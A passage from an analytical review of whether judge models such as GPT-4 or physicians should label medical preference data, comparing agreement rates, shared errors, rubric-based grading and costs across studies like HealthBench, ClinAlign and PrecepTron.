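| Part of the test set | Pairs | How the team built it |
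|---|---|---|
| Easy | 238 | GPT-4 Turbo's answer against one from GPT-3.5 or a Mixtral model |
| Hard | 196 | Answers from models with the highest and nearly highest scores |
| Length | 180 | The larger Llama 3 model against the smaller one, with answers of equal length but clearly different scores |
| Human | 163 | Pairs on which the experts and GPT-4 disagreed |

The experts therefore confirmed GPT-4's label on 614 of 777 pairs, or 79%. The error rate in the training labels may not be 21%, because the team selected the test pairs by the models that wrote the answers. More easy pairs would have lowered the share of disagreements, and more hard ones would have raised it. The training data has its own mix of easy and hard pairs, which nobody has matched to the mix in the test set.

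The team removed 223 of the original 1,000 pairs because the experts disagreed, both answers were wrong, or the question was faulty. Similar pairs remain in the training data. GPT-4's label was wrong on 16% of the original 1,000 if it was right on all 223 removed pairs, and on 39% if none of the 223 had a correct label.

The annotation page showed the experts GPT-4's score, rank and written assessment for each answer right above the voting buttons, so they did not judge independently of it. A visible verdict tends to influence people, and experts who had not seen it would probably have disagreed with GPT-4 more often. However, some disagreements may not be errors. The experts were instructed to avoid rewarding verbosity, whereas GPT-4 was instructed to consider richness of information, so the two could agree on every medical fact and still choose different answers.

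One result from this test set supports the claim that training can work despite some wrong labels. The team trained a reward model on GPT-4's medical labels and some general preference data, then tested it on the 163 pairs where the experts had overruled GPT-4. Its preferences matched the experts' on 77% of them. If GPT-4's mistakes had followed a consistent pattern, a reward model trained on its labels should have learned to repeat them. Many of the mistakes therefore look like random noise that averaged out in training.

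But reward models trained without UltraMedical's data agreed with the experts on 69% to 75% of the same pairs, so the medical labels can explain only a small part of the success. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues themselves conclude that GPT-4's feedback works well in general domains but has limitations in medicine.

### Agreement between models, and shared errors

The best numbers for the argument from consistency come from a more recent study, *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which built a general Chinese preference dataset around the official catalogue of university subjects. GPT-4 and five open models compared pairs of answers on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, criteria close to Aquila-Med's. Jin and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because models in early tests often gave similar answers the same score when judging them separately. They showed each model every pair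 in both orders and averaged its scores.

On a random sample of 300 pairs, the models agreed with one another about 90% to 96% of the time. Three doctoral students in computer science agreed with one another on only 77% to 80%. Agreement between a student and a model ranged from 74% to 90%, so on average the students agreed more with the models than with their fellow students. The general studies all show this pattern:

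| Study | Human raters | People with one another | Judge models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Three students | 55–58% | 59–61% |
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | Annotators of an earlier dataset | 73–77% | 78% |
| Jin and colleagues | Three doctoral students | 77–80% | 74–90% |

The levels differ between rows partly because the studies treated ties differently and used pairs of different difficulty. No row involves clinicians.

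The comparison in *TaP* also slightly favours the models. The students could declare a tie, but a model's averaged scores on four criteria will rarely be exactly equal for both answers. And each model's verdict combined two readings of the pair, which removes some random variation, while each student gave a single verdict.

Models may agree often because they are usually right or because they make the same mistakes. A rough calculation can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose that every pair has a correct label and that all raters err independently. The students' average agreement of 78% then implies that each was right about 88% of the time, and the average agreement of 83% between students and models implies that the models were right about 94% of the time. Two such models would agree on 88% of pairs, but the actual average was 93%. This suggests that the models share some errors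 but agree mostly because they are right.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on a judge's labels, but it can't reveal errors that the students and models share. If a long, fluent answer omits a contraindication, a computer scientist may well miss the omission too. Everyone then agrees on the wrong label, and the calculation counts it as correct.

Questions with an answer key avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges and found that a judge overrates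 models weaker than itself, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The risk is greatest in a procedure like Aquila-Med's, where GPT-4 judged its own answers.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three current language models with two judges that return only probabilities. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. When Jev, one of the probability-only judges, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

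Some of this may not harm preference data. None of the seven sets is medical. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy human labels or a shared tendency to score too low could also make the judges agree more with one another than with people. A judge that scores both answers too low by the same amount still ranks them correctly. These points account less well for the multiple-choice results.

Defenders of AI feedback can accept that judges share errors and still argue that the method is worth using, because human labels have faults too. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while a model's is "low-noise and high-bias". In practice, a model can label most pairs while people use their limited time to correct its bias. Lambert describes later work that sends difficult pairs to people and leaves the rest to a model. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human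 Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites research that combines plentiful, biased AI labels with a few high-quality human ones and proves when the mixture can recover human preferences.

Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work better. This is at most a minor drawback for a medical team, which could not afford a full set of human labels anyway.

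Sending only difficult pairs to physicians has a more serious weakness. Developers normally find these pairs by looking for cases where the judge is unsure or several judges disagree, so they miss any mistake that every judge makes with confidence. Physicians would find such mistakes only if they also checked pairs drawn at random.

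## The case for starting from clinicians' judgements

A preference label in medicine should show which answer a good clinician would rather give a patient. Supporters of starting from clinicians' judgements argue that a model's label is only a guess at this preference, so clinicians have to state it. But once clinicians have ranked some answers, written criteria or scored examples, a model can apply their judgements to far more answers than they could read.

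Kocaman (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, objects that using a model as the judge is circular, because someone has to check that the judge knows enough medicine, and a model that does would be more useful answering the questions itself. Kocaman also cites a test in which medical professionals answered 82% of questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 56%. Neither point is decisive, because spotting a mistake can be easier than writing a good answer, and current models know far more than GPT-4 did.

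A stronger version of the argument would hold even if the model knew every relevant fact. A clinician's preference also reflects judgements about how much risk to accept, when to send someone to hospital and what to leave out for a frightened patient. The model would still have to learn how clinicians weigh the facts in making those judgements.

### Clinicians choose between answers

The most direct method is to have clinicians rank the answers. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Zhongjing*, a year before Aquila-Med, for a Chinese medical model with 13 billion parameters. Six annotators, all physicians or medical postgraduates, ranked 20,000 of the model's outputs. The model wrote four answers to each question, and annotators ranked them independently. If two annotators disagreed on the order, another medical expert decided.

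Zhongjing's annotators had to put safety first, professionalism second and fluency third. Accuracy counted as part of safety, and whenever two qualities conflicted, the higher-priority one decided the ranking. In the invented warfarin example, where the scores were added up, the longer answer won by two points even though it never mentioned bleeding. Under this rule, that omission alone would put it last, however complete the rest was. The annotator would still have to notice the omission, but a physician very probably would.

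Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on the rankings and then used reinforcement learning to improve the medical model. If all four answers to a question contained errors, which an ordinary preference pair can't record, the team replaced them with an admission that the model didn't know.

Compared with a version that skipped this stage, the finished model improved most in safety and answer length, and only a little in professionalism and fluency. GPT-4 scored the last two to save the experts' time, but only human experts judged safety. The comparison shows that expert feedback helped, but not that GPT-4's feedback would have helped less, because the team didn't train another version on GPT-4's rankings of the same outputs.

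Kocaman used physicians' choices to evaluate finished models. Physicians compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers from two medical models, without knowing which model wrote which. The 500 test cases were new, so no model could have seen them in training. For each of factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, the physicians could prefer either answer, call them equal or reject both. On summaries of patient records, they preferred the smaller medical model for factuality 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. Kocaman also had GPT-4o judge the answers, and its ratings differed markedly from the physicians'. But the two tasks were not quite the same, because GPT-4o had to give one overall ranking, with special emphasis on conciseness, while the physicians judged each criterion separately.

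Both medical models came from John Snow Labs, the company that ran the study. The paper calls the physicians external contractors in one place and employees in another. Hiding the models' names reduces the risk of bias, but the company also chose the tasks and criteria. Kocaman acknowledges that training for brevity may explain the medical models' lead in conciseness.

CLEVER is more informative about physicians as judges, and its results are not entirely reassuring. Kocaman measured the physicians' agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical ratings and near 0 when raters agree no more than by chance. When they compared the smaller medical model with GPT-4o on factuality, the correlation for single raters was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the variant. The physicians agreed most on conciseness, which takes the least medical knowledge to judge. When they judged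 the same material again two weeks later, they changed about 17% of their labels. Some of the disagreement on factuality may have arisen because both answers were mostly correct, so there was little difference between them to judge.

Clinicians' preferences may also depend more on an answer's depth and detail than on its accuracy. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made a larger collection of 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who asked their own questions and chose between two models' answers. Only about a third of the questions resembled exam-style recall. Among the 153 comments in which clinicians explained a choice, about a third cited depth and detail, and a fifth cited accuracy.

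Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, go further and call clinicians' preferences a poor proxy for safety. They analysed 26,804 blind comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers on separate criteria. In 46% of the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

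But most of that 46% consists of ties. The preferred answer scored lower for harmlessness in only 4% of comparisons and higher in 54%. So when clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the safer answer about 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy is 97%. Both percentages may be slightly too high, because the same person chose the answer and scored it, and people tend to make their scores fit their choice. The results still suggest that clinicians rarely prefer an answer they consider less safe, and that many pairs contain no safety difference.

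Elhassan and colleagues recommend collecting scores alongside preferences. In their adjusted ranking, they reverse a preference if the same clinician scored the losing answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. A developer could apply the same rule to preference pairs before training.

### Clinicians write the rubric

With a rubric, a clinician decides what a good answer to a particular question has to contain, and a model only checks whether it is there. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians contributed to it. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, describe the scoring. Each criterion in a rubric carries points, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for an error or a danger. A grader model decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The score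 for a conversation is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

An invented rubric for the warfarin question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor approves it | +8 | Met | Not met |
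| Suggests a safer way to relieve the pain | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen as if it were safe | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 18/22 = 0.82 | −4/22 = −0.18 |

The short answer now wins easily. Like a reference answer, the rubric supplies the knowledge that the judge lacked before.

The design works only if the grader can match answers to criteria reliably. OpenAI tested this with physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. As Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) summarise in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 averages the grader's scores for identifying criteria that are met and criteria that are not, and a perfect score is 1. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as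 often as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. A later check in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) produced almost the same macro F1, 0.707.

These 34 shared criteria are not typical of HealthBench. In the part of the benchmark used in *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria were each written by physicians for a single conversation. Hisada and colleagues tested nine set-ups of recent models on criteria of this kind, using 997 physician-approved verdicts. All nine scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on a balanced F1 measure, while individual physicians scored 0.76 against one another, with a kappa of 0.51. The comparison favours the models, because the researchers measured them against labels on which physicians had already settled their disagreements. Even so, current models seem well able to check a specific criterion.

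Breaking a judgement into small questions probably helps too. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a judge that answered yes-or-no questions agreed with a panel of six experts at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for a judge that gave holistic scores based on general principles.

Even a good grader cannot make up for a flawed rubric, though. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, and more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original rubrics. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first-aid advice. Another rubric awarded seven points for stopping a medication and also deducted ten for stopping it, apparently because several physicians had contributed without reconciling their criteria. A model trained on these scores would learn from the flawed criteria as readily as from the sound ones.

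Rubrics also depend on the local health system. One conversation about acute chest pain came from Brazil, and its translated rubric still required the Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers in Japanese met that criterion. Physicians then approved a version with Japan's emergency number (119), and 48 of the same 54 answers met it.

### ClinAlign: physicians' rubrics as a training signal

HealthBench is an evaluation, but *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train models. It started from the same kind of data as Aquila-Med, medical questions with two answers each. One of its authors, Xidong Wang, was also first author on CMB, the source of Aquila-Med's four criteria.

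Lyu and colleagues collected 103,575 questions with paired answers from public preference datasets, and GPT-5.1 identified 7,034 of them as medical. These pairs had preference labels, mostly from ordinary users, and the researchers asked three physicians to label each pair again. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, with an overall kappa of 0.47. The physicians' labels matched the original labels only 60% to 64% of the time.

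If all three physicians agree on 55.2% of pairs and exactly two of them agree on the rest, any two physicians agree about 70% of the time on average. That is only six to ten percentage points more often than physicians agree with users. The gap supports the claim that clinicians want something different from lay users. But two physicians still disagree on about 30% of pairs, which shows that much of the difference between any two labels has nothing to do with medical training.

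The majority vote became the consensus label, and the team then built a rubric for each pair:

1. GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the physicians' preference, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria that a reader could check in the text.
2. A physician marked criteria that were wrong or ambiguous and pointed out what was missing.
3. A second physician checked the proposed changes and the revised rubric. If the two did not agree, the rubric went back for another round.
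4. GPT-5.1 put the approved rubric into a standard format without changing its content.

Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round, and none needed more than three.

Lyu and colleagues trained with a form of reinforcement learning rather than DPO. The model writes eight answers to a question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. A fixed judge model, Qwen3-32B, scored each answer against the rubric. On a sample of HealthBench criteria, its verdicts had matched GPT-4.1's 87.6% of the time.

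The physicians also helped condense the rubrics into 119 general principles, sorted by features such as the urgency of the case and the expertise of the user. GPT-5.1 could use these to write rubrics for new questions that no physician had seen, including 16,872 from the UltraMedical collection. For a small model with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Safety and ethics (LLMEval-Med) |
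|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's draft rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Rubrics revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from the principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 15.0 to 33.4 on the hard questions. That put it ahead of OpenAI's o3 (31.6) and behind Baichuan-M2 (34.7), a medical model of similar size.

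Physicians' revisions to the rubrics made little difference on the hard questions, where the drafts alone produced 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained with the revised rubrics. Across all of HealthBench, revision added 4.1 points, but the safety and ethics score was 3.6 points lower with the revised rubrics than with the drafts. Lyu and colleagues credit the revisions with making safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the safety and ethics score does not support that claim.

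GPT-5.1 knew which answer the physicians had preferred when it wrote its draft rubrics, so the drafts already included their judgement, and we can't conclude that physicians are hardly needed. To measure their full contribution, the team would have had to train another model on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote from its own preferences or from the original users' labels. Without that comparison, ClinAlign shows that a process starting from clinicians' judgements works well, but not how much worse it would work without them.

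### A judge tuned on physicians' scores

Researchers can also use clinicians' scores to train the judge. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to written answers in seven studies. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The team tested how well existing models could reproduce the physicians' scores, then trained a judge called PrecepTron on a small part of those scores.

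GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received the published rubric for five tasks and scored the same answers as the physicians. The next table shows how often each judge's score was close to the physicians' score, meaning within one point on a 0-to-5 scale or within 10% of the maximum on other scales. The last column shows how often physicians agreed with one another. Qwen3-32B is the open model from which the team built PrecepTron.

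| Task | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of difficult published cases | 87% | 74% | 83% | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 30% | 28% | 68% | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Decisions on patient management | 71% | 84% | 80% | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Quality of consultation notes | 75% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
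| Diagnosis in the emergency department | 87% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

None of the three large commercial models matched the physicians on all five tasks. The models also disagreed with one another, and none was consistently strict or lenient. Claude gave the lowest scores for the difficult published cases but was more generous than the physicians on the emergency department task. A developer who checks a judge on one medical task therefore can't assume that it will behave the same way on another.

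The team built PrecepTron using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Each task needed only 2 to 46 cases, although a case could have many scored answers. Agreement rose on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The largest gain, from 46% to 61% on the 19-point rubric, came from 93 scored answers to just two cases.

Most answers in these studies had high scores, so the team repeated the rarer low- and middle-scoring ones when training the judge. Without this step, the judge's scores drifted towards the most common ones, and its kappa for consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

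Changing the prompt did not achieve the same result. When the team gave Qwen3-32B five scored examples in its prompt, agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. They also tried GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts automatically, and agreement on patient management fell from 72% to 63%. Each method helped on some tasks, but not consistently. The team tested them only on Qwen3-32B, so a stronger model such as GPT-5 might make better use of examples.

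PrecepTron looks less impressive when agreement is measured with a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. On patient management, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini reached 0.86 to 0.88 and PrecepTron reached 0.78. On the emergency cases, the other three reached 0.72 to 0.77 and PrecepTron reached 0.60, lower than Qwen3-32B scored before the extra training. PrecepTron was clearly ahead of all three only on the difficult published cases.

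Part of the improvement may not matter for preference data. GPT-5 scored answers on the 19-point rubric 15 percentage points lower than physicians on average, which helps to explain its 30% agreement. Uniform strictness does not harm preference pairs. Buckley and colleagues did not test how often PrecepTron picks the better of two answers to the same question, so its value for labelling preference pairs is unproven.

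PrecepTron also learns any weakness in the physicians' standards. When the researchers showed GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens of a case, about 40 words, it still earned at least 80% of the points on four of five patient-management questions. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the rubrics, which come from published studies, sometimes reward a good guess as much as sound reasoning. A judge trained to apply such a rubric as physicians do will also reward good guesses.

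### Cost, small panels and disagreement

The costs Lyu and colleagues published for ClinAlign are the best reply to the most obvious objection, that physicians are too expensive. Their 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80, or $2.16 per pair including the rubric. At the same rate, Aquila-Med's 9,019 free-text pairs would have taken about 810 hours and cost roughly $19,500. Where physicians cost $100 an hour, they would have cost $81,000, still well below the $150,000 estimated earlier for a single opinion on each pair.

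The hours come to only 5.4 minutes per pair, which is worrying because three physicians labelled each pair and at least two worked on its rubric. If the total covers all of this work, each physician spent little more than a minute on average. That is hardly enough time to read two long answers carefully, let alone look up an unfamiliar drug.

Teams can also save physicians' time by having a model write the first draft of the criteria. In Hisada and colleagues' project, specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. They mostly accepted the model's changes to drug names, institutions and guidelines, and focused on adjusting points, splitting overloaded criteria and removing unsuitable ones. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 scored answers when tuning a judge, which even a small academic group could manage.

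Small panels are harder to defend. Six annotators supplied the preferences behind Zhongjing, and CLEVER's agreement test used three physicians. PrecepTron reproduces the standards of the physicians who supplied its scores, whether or not other physicians would share them. Buckley and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because a hospital could replace the original scores with its own specialists' scores and get a judge suited to local practice.

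Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in their HealthBench verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most erratic physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. One unusually harsh physician is therefore unlikely to badly distort the verdicts of a small panel. The panel's members can still share a blind spot, such as a drug or guideline that none of them uses.

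The most serious objection to starting from clinicians' judgements is that physicians disagree so often that "the clinician's preference" may not exist. They disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench verdicts, and at least one of the three ClinAlign physicians dissented on 45% of the pairs. Collecting several votes on each pair can help if most of the disagreement is random error. Two ClinAlign physicians agreed 70% of the time on average. If they erred independently, each would have been right about 82% of the time and the majority of three about 91% of the time. When all three agreed, they would have been right in 99% of cases, so a cautious developer could train only on the 3,900 or so unanimous pairs.

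These estimates are probably too optimistic, because physicians who learned from the same textbooks can share mistakes, just as judge models do. Keeping only unanimous pairs would also remove many of the close decisions that a model could learn the most from.

Some disagreement among physicians comes from the questions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguous. Uncertainty in medical knowledge had no such effect. Developers could therefore reduce disagreement by adding missing details, such as the patient's age or other medicines, before asking for a verdict, but only modestly, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers, and disagreed on borderline ones.

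Supporters of GPT-4's verdicts can cite the same figures. If two physicians agree on only 70% of pairs, it would be unreasonable to reject a judge model for agreeing with a physician no more often than that. The case for the judge then depends on whether its disagreements resemble those of a second physician or include dangerous errors that a physician would have caught.

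## How often the judge agrees with physicians

We have no physicians' check of Aquila-Med's labels, so the closest substitute is CMB's test of the same four criteria. Wang and colleagues drew 320 answers at random from 11 models, ranging from strong to barely usable. Three annotators with professional medical knowledge scored each answer on the criteria, and GPT-4 scored the models' answers under the same guidelines.

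### CMB's test of the four criteria

GPT-4 and the annotators ranked the 11 models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93. The only difference Wang and colleagues mention is that the annotators ranked ChatGPT first, slightly ahead of GPT-4 (average scores of 4.53 and 4.52), while GPT-4 ranked itself first. But a single swap of neighbours among 11 models would give a correlation of 0.99, so the rankings must have differed elsewhere too, perhaps on the separate criteria.

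Agreement on single answers was weaker. On each criterion, the Pearson correlation between GPT-4's scores and the annotators' average was above 0.71. For preference data, it matters how often two raters with such a correlation would put two answers in the same order. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability is:

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.71 corresponds to 75% agreement on which of two answers is better. This is only a rough guide, because CMB's scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5, and it probably overstates the agreement. Two answers drawn at random often come from models that are far apart in quality, since the annotators' average scores ranged from 2.26 to 4.53. Such pairs are easier to order than two competent answers to the same question.

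Overall scores can also match when the scores on individual criteria differ. DoctorGLM, a weak Chinese medical model, averaged 2.71 from the annotators and 2.67 from GPT-4. But GPT-4 rated its fluency a full point higher (4.74 against 3.74) and its completeness 0.7 points lower (1.65 against 2.35). GPT-4 scored the whole question set and the annotators only a sample, but sampling alone is unlikely to produce gaps this large. The two differences largely cancel in a plain average, but they may not if a judge picks an overall winner and weighs the criteria in its own way.

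Wang and colleagues also repeated GPT-4's scoring three times. The nine medical models kept their order, and among the nine general models only Yi-34B changed place. Most average scores had a standard deviation below 0.1 between runs. The clearest exception was GPT-4's own answers, whose proficiency score had a standard deviation of 0.29. Random variation in single scores would almost disappear in an average over 208 questions, so something else must have changed between those runs, perhaps the answers.

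None of these results validates Aquila-Med's labels, which came from a judge that compared two answers, apparently without a reference answer. The 0.93 figure and the stable rankings are also based on averages over many answers, not single verdicts.

### Ranking models and labelling pairs

A judge can rank models reliably even if it mislabels many individual pairs. Suppose that model A gives a better answer than model B to each of 200 questions, and that the judge picks the better answer 65% of the time, with independent errors. On average, A wins 130 of the 200 comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 7. A would win 100 or fewer only about once in 100,000 repetitions, so the judge almost always ranks the two models correctly, even though about 70 of its 200 verdicts are wrong.

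The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy and applies each one to a dataset the size of Aquila-Med's free-text pairs.

| Judge's accuracy on a pair | Chance of ranking the two models correctly | Wrong labels among 9,019 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 91% | 4,059 |
| 65% | Over 99.99% | 3,157 |
| 80% | Over 99.99% | 1,804 |
| 95% | Over 99.99% | 451 |

Once the judge labels at least 65% of pairs correctly, the ranking gives practically no information about how much higher its accuracy is. The ranking should be near-perfect whether the judge mislabels a third of the pairs or a twentieth.

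Rankings are harder to get right when the models are close in quality. If model A gives the better answer to only 120 of the 200 questions, a judge with 65% accuracy awards it 106 wins on average and ranks the models correctly about 79% of the time. CMB's 11 models were mostly much further apart than that, which made a high rank correlation easy to achieve.

Adding questions to the benchmark makes the judge's ranking of models more reliable only if its errors are independent across questions. If the judge consistently scores one model's style too highly, it will misrank that model however many questions the benchmark has.

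### Agreement across healthcare studies

Many other teams have compared judge models with people. In their review of 134 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues summarise the three most common measures:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

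The table covers at most 35 of the 134 studies, because its 36 entries include at least one study twice. More studies may well have compared their judges with people, since some teams used other measures, such as accuracy or F1. The medians still describe a minority of the field, and probably the more successful part, because a team that finds poor agreement has less reason to use the judge and publish the figure.

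The ranges also leave out some of the worst results that Li and colleagues mention in their text. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators on medical concepts at a kappa of 0.78, but the kappa fell to 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. In another, a judge's raw agreement was 0.83 with at least one expert but only about 0.5 with the experts' majority. Both lower figures fall below the reported range for their measure, so the ranges must include only the better result from each study.

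Agreement depends heavily on the task. The highest raw agreement, 0.96, came from a panel of four models that rated multiple-choice questions written from clinical guidelines. A judge that checked 13,290 single statements in summaries of hospital stays reached 0.89. Agreement was 0.73 on answers to people seeking mental health counselling, where much depends on tone. Correlations also vary. GPT-4 reached 0.92 when it scored how well a system gathered information from a patient, but GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on the safety of counselling replies.

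Agreement can be low even on a narrow task. The lowest raw agreement, 0.66, came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a link between two biomedical terms was correct, too broad, too narrow or absent. Fine distinctions between categories can be as hard for a judge as questions of tone. The PrecepTron comparison also showed that a strong model does not do well on every task.

### The same verdicts at 83% and 52%

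*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), the study with two very different agreement rates, had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and conversations between doctors and patients. In each pair, one summary came from Llama 2 70B and the other from GPT-3.5. Four medical experts independently judged 246 of these pairs on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, without knowing which model had written which summary. Like GPT-4, they could choose either summary or declare a tie.

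GPT-4's verdict matched that of at least one expert in 83% of pairs. It matched the majority of the experts in only 52%.

The higher figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because the experts disagreed so often that almost any verdict had a supporter. All four gave the same verdict on 19% of pairs, and at least three did so on 54%. From these shares one can work out how well a judge would do by picking one of the three verdicts at random:

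- If all four experts agree (19% of pairs), the random verdict matches them a third of the time.
- If they split three to one (35%), it matches somebody two-thirds of the time.
- In the remaining 46%, the experts' verdicts cover either two or all three of the options, so it matches somebody at least two-thirds of the time and possibly always.

Random verdicts would match at least one expert in 60% to 76% of pairs, so GPT-4's 83% is only a little better than chance.

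GPT-4's 52% agreement with the experts' majority verdict also has a high baseline. That verdict was a tie in 49% of pairs, either because most experts saw no difference or because they split evenly, so a script that always answered "tie" would have scored only about three percentage points lower than GPT-4. Given how often GPT-4 and the majority chose each verdict, they would have agreed on about 36% of pairs by chance, which puts kappa at roughly 0.24.

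Chen and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt that added definitions of the criteria, step-by-step reasoning and a warning about invented facts. Agreement with the majority rose from 48% to 52%, but with about 50 pairs in each of the five datasets, that gain could easily be chance.

Ties also account for most of the 42 pairs in which GPT-4 matched no expert. In 23 of them, GPT-4 declared a tie and the experts chose a winner, often between two very similar summaries. In another 12, GPT-4 declared a tie while the experts split two against two, which a majority vote would also have counted as a tie. In the other 7, GPT-4 chose a summary that none of the four experts had chosen, often because it had overlooked a subtle clinical difference.

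A mistaken tie is fairly harmless in training data because it produces no preference pair. A developer would have dropped 35 of the 42 pairs and kept 7 bad labels. There could be more bad labels, because GPT-4 could also oppose the majority while agreeing with one expert. GPT-4 declared so many ties partly because the team ran each comparison in both orders and counted any verdict that changed as a tie.

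Whether Aquila-Med's judge could declare ties matters a great deal for the quality of its labels. The experts' majority had no preference in about half of the pairs. Without a tie option, the judge would have had to pick a winner in those pairs too, and its labels would have recorded differences that the panel as a whole did not see.

The study also shows that a judge can rank models well even when its labels for individual pairs are poor. GPT-4 and the experts agreed on barely half of the pairs, but both preferred Llama 2's summaries overall. Among the pairs where GPT-4 named a winner, it preferred Llama 2's summary 66% of the time, and the experts did so 68% of the time. The ranking was unreliable with fewer pairs. On one set of 47, GPT-4 favoured Llama 2 and the experts narrowly favoured GPT-3.5.

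Chen and colleagues tested how well an expert would do at the same task by setting aside one expert at a time and using the majority of the other three as the reference. The excluded expert matched the reference in 45% of pairs on average, and GPT-4 in 47%. The paper gives the experts' figure as 47.4% in some places, but the four individual results average 45.1%. Either way, GPT-4 predicted the majority about as well as an expert did, and both did poorly. OpenBioLLM, a model trained on biomedical text, matched it in only 38% of pairs, so medical specialisation did not make it a better judge.

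### Short answers and single rubric items

Physicians agree far more when each judgement is small. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQADE, a benchmark built from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for a state examination. Each question has one gap to fill with a word or short technical term. Five models filled the gaps, and physicians and nine judge models marked each answer as correct or incorrect with the flashcard's answer in view. If that answer is "vitamin K", "phylloquinone" is also correct because it is the chemical name, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague.

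Ten physicians marked the answers to the same 200 questions. Any two of them agreed on 84% of the answers on average, with a kappa of 0.61. Philipp and colleagues then compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and each judge model with the majority of all ten:

| Rater | Agreement with the majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A physician, on average | 88.3% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0.69 |
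| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.5% | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B (the weakest judge) | 69.2% | 0.33 |

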